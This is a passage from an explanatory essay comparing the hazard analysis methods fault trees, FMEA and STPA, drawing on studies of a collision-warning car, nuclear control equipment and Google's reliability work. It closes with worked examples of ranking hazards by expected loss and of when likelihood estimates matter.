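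Before each task, the group had two hours of training in the method, then two hours to agree on a list of software safety requirements, meaning things the software must do or avoid to keep the system safe.

| Average over three systems | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement reported | 40% | 63% | 70% |
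| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA produced the most requirements and took the longest, but on these averages it produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

The differences in the first row were statistically significant, but each average comes from only three lists. The three shares add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement again whenever another method produced it. If so, the figures do not show whether STPA found everything the fault trees did and more, or mostly different requirements. Nobody had drawn up a complete list of requirements in advance, so 44% is a share of the requirements the students reported, and the share of all possible requirements is unknown. Counting also gives a trivial requirement the same weight as one that prevents a collision.

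The design may have helped STPA, because the types in the second row came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws. But the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, so the experiment is better evidence about beginners than about professionals.

### Two analysts and one car

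A second comparison used experienced analysts and got a different result. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One team member, with about five years of research experience, had already analysed the system with STPA. Another, with 20 years in industry, then applied FMEA to the same documents without seeing the STPA results. The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21.

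When the team matched the two lists, two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to cover two FMEA hazards each. Counting each of those pairs once leaves 30 distinct hazards:

| Found by | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |

Only the STPA analyst listed the danger that a false signal could make the car brake with nothing in front of it. The FMEA analyst listed eight hazards that the STPA analyst missed, including a failure to switch back to manual braking and an attacker who imitates one of the car's sensors. These eight are evidence against the claim by STPA's developers that it finds everything the older methods find. The developers could reply that a better STPA analyst would have found them, but a better FMEA analyst might also have found the eleven hazards that only the STPA analyst listed.

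In this study, FMEA found about as many software hazards as STPA, although STPA's developers had also argued that older methods cannot identify software errors. STPA did better at identifying causes, because its analyst considered what would happen if each signal were missing, wrong or late. Neither analyst found a hazard involving human error, which Sulaman and colleagues attribute to the small part people play in the system. The analysts took about the same time, but nobody measured it precisely.

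The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both analysts missed. STPA found 11 of the 19 distinct hazards on the FMEA list, or 58%. If it also found 58% of all the hazards there were, the total is

$$N \approx \frac{22 \times 19}{11} = 38$$

which leaves eight that neither analyst found. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next. The estimate assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. In practice some hazards are obvious to everyone, which makes the estimate too low, while methods that look in different places make it too high.

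Because only one analyst used each method, any difference in the results could come from the method or the analyst. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts using STPA on the same sources would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Two analysts both using STPA might therefore have disagreed about the car as much as these two did. Testing this would require several analysts for each method.

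The totals also depend on what counts as one hazard. "Incorrect brake pressure because the accelerator signal is missing" is on the STPA list, but Leveson and Thomas would call the missing signal a cause and probably combine several such entries into one hazard. An analyst who divides hazards more finely gets a higher total without making the car any safer.

### Nuclear control equipment

The Electric Power Research Institute sponsored a comparison of traditional and newer hazard analysis methods for the digital equipment that controls nuclear plants. The comparison found that no single method in its existing form could deal with all the equipment's hazards, and suggested combining two established methods instead of inventing another. Sandia National Laboratories then developed Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS), which builds on STPA and fault trees.

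The two methods fit together because an analyst can put an error that STPA revealed, such as the pharmacist's approval of an outdated draft, into a fault tree and see what else has to go wrong before it harms a patient. Nothing else had to go wrong for the child who received 150 mg, because the nurses' table of maximum doses ignored weight. For an adult whose dose exceeds the maximum in the table, the nurse would also have to miss the error. The hospital could deal first with the errors that need no second failure, without estimating any probabilities. This ordering is crude, since two common failures can coincide more often than one rare failure happens alone, but it uses information that a list of unsafe control actions lacks.

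### Google's account of its own systems

Google has used STPA on some of its most complex software. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, written for the computing association USENIX, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain that the company used to manage reliability mainly with error budgets, which set how much failure a service may have in a given period. This worked well for simple web services, but they think the budget for a privacy breach or permanent data loss has to be zero.

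The main example is a program that reduces the computing capacity reserved for a service when the service seems to need less. In 2021 the program received a figure for one critical service that was far too low. It calculated a smaller reservation, as its designers intended, and delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could object. But no one was told that a change was pending, and the reduction caused a significant outage when it took effect.

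In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action was reducing the service's reservation below what it needed, and the cause was false feedback. Google's engineers had worked hard on calculating the new reservation but understood the incoming usage figures less well. They report the same imbalance in other systems. They also note that the system was in a hazardous state for weeks before the outage, long enough for people to notice if they had known what to look for.

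According to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, each analysis takes a matter of engineer-weeks, and together they have found hundreds of scenarios that engineers could fix before they led to an outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not report the size of the teams, how many outages the work would have prevented, or how many of the same scenarios Google's usual reviews would have found. The 2021 case would also have been harder to predict than it was to explain three years later, when it was known which of hundreds of plausible scenarios had come true.

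Google could test STPA more strictly by giving old design documents to analysts who do not know which systems later failed. Half the analysts could use STPA and half the company's usual review. Google would then count how many of the real outages each group had listed, and how many other scenarios the company would have had to investigate to prevent those outages.

### The missing test on AI

None of these comparisons involved a language model or an AI agent. The closest study is by Carlucci and colleagues, who applied three methods to the same AI coding agent, but all three were based on systems thinking. They rejected fault trees and FMEA without trying them, arguing that a fault tree needs a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have, and that FMEA focuses on the failures of single parts.

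These are sensible reasons to expect STPA to do better on AI agents. But a similar argument implied that FMEA would miss the car's software hazards, and FMEA did not miss them. Until someone has several teams analyse the same AI system with different methods, the case for STPA for AI agents depends on theory and on evidence from other kinds of machine.

### Two hazards and one budget

No organisation can fix hundreds of scenarios at once. Google's engineers used quick patches for some and scheduled longer repairs for others. FMEA, unlike STPA, includes a step for ranking hazards. In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, the FMEA analyst rated each hazard from 1 to 5 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it would be to detect, then multiplied the ratings. The manual braking failure scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 and the attacker 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. The team warns that this score can mislead, because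 both hazards could end in a crash.

In an invented example, the hospital has to rank two hazards. Under hazard A, the ordering software sends an order to the wrong ward and the patient's medicine is late. This happens 100 times a year and costs $1,000 each time. Under hazard B, a corrupted drug table leads to wrong doses across the whole hospital. The hospital's best estimate is one such event every 50 years, at a cost of $10 million. The expected losses are $100,000 a year for A and $200,000 a year for B.

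The hospital has records of A, but B has never happened, and the estimate of its frequency could be ten times too high or too low. The expected loss from B is therefore between $20,000 and $2 million a year, and either hazard could have the larger expected loss.

Suppose the hospital can afford only one repair. Rewriting the code that chooses the ward would eliminate A. Keeping a second drug table and comparing it with the first every night would prevent 80% of the events under B.

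| If B happens | Repairing A saves per year | Repairing B saves per year |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 500 years | $100,000 | $16,000 |
| Once in 50 years | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Once in 5 years | $100,000 | $1.6 million |

A manager who decides by expected loss would repair B. If the three rows are equally likely, repairing B saves $592,000 on average, because the high estimate raises the average far more than the low one reduces it. The choice could still be wrong, but the managers do not need B's exact frequency to make it. The two repairs save the same amount if B happens once in 80 years, so the managers only have to judge whether B happens more often than that.

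They can also work out how much a better estimate would be worth. Knowing the true frequency would change their choice only in the top row, where they would repair A instead of B and save $100,000 instead of $16,000. The chance of being in that row is one in three, so a study to find the frequency is worth at most $28,000 for each year the repair lasts.

A manager who chooses repairs by worst-case severity would also repair B, even if B happened once in 10,000 years and the repair saved an average of $800 a year. That makes sense if a $10 million loss would close the hospital. Otherwise, the rule lets anyone claim the whole budget by describing a large enough disaster, however unlikely.

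If the manager prefers whatever can be eliminated completely, A comes first. An advantage of this rule is that the hospital can verify the result by sending test orders to every ward. But A would still come first if it happened once a year and cost the hospital only $1,000. The rule can also lead an organisation to spend its time on software faults it can fix completely while leaving a harder and more dangerous problem unaddressed.

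### Decisions that need a likelihood

Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates of likelihood and harm cannot support real trade-offs. The hospital's choice between A and B mostly supports this claim. From a list of scenarios, the managers would have learned how each hazard arises and how to stop it, but not which repair to buy. The estimate can be rough, though. If A had cost only $10,000 a year, repairing B would have been better across the whole range, even with a tenfold uncertainty.

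Pricing insurance requires a more precise estimate. An insurer that covers the hospital against B has to collect at least the expected loss in premiums, and a range of $20,000 to $2 million is too wide to set a price. From the worst case, the insurer knows how much it might have to pay, but not how often. It could cap the payout or share the risk with other insurers, but it would still need a frequency to price the remaining risk.

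Checking a limit on tolerable risk requires a likelihood estimate whenever the limit is a rate, such as the hospital's limit of one harmed patient a year. Fixing every scenario that an STPA finds would not show that the hospital meets this limit, because the analysts may have missed some scenarios and some fixes may work only part of the time. Checking a fixed limit on what the system may do, such as the maximum dose, requires no likelihood estimate.

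### Decisions that do not

The hospital can remove a design flaw without estimating how often it causes harm, provided the repair is cheap and has no serious side effects. Suppose a programmer can add an automatic check of the drug table for $5,000, and the check would catch one kind of corruption that could cost $10 million. Over ten years, the check pays for itself if that corruption would otherwise happen more often than once every 20,000 years. The hospital still has to judge that the corruption is more frequent than this, but few people would need a risk assessment to be confident about it, and the judgement doesn't need to be written down.

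The same applies to naming the person who can suspend the model, or telling Google's engineers that a capacity reduction is pending. Leveson's objection to likelihoods is strongest for decisions like these, because a low estimate could only serve as an excuse for leaving the flaw in place.

Likelihood can still matter when a safeguard has side effects. To decide how large a change in a patient's weight should block an order, the hospital's managers need to know how often the block would prevent an overdose and how often it would delay an urgent medicine. They can find out by running the rule on last year's records, which contain many weight changes.

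Decisions are hardest when a safeguard is expensive and the harm it would prevent has never happened. Suppose an AI company could delay a model for six months at a cost of $1 billion, and the extra safety work would halve the chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The delay is worth it if that chance is above 2%. One expert thinks it is 0.5% and another thinks it is 10%, and there are no past disasters to check their estimates against. An STPA could help the company find cheaper safeguards, which might make the delay unnecessary. If it doesn't, the company still has to decide whether to delay, and releasing the model on schedule means acting as if the chance is below 2%.
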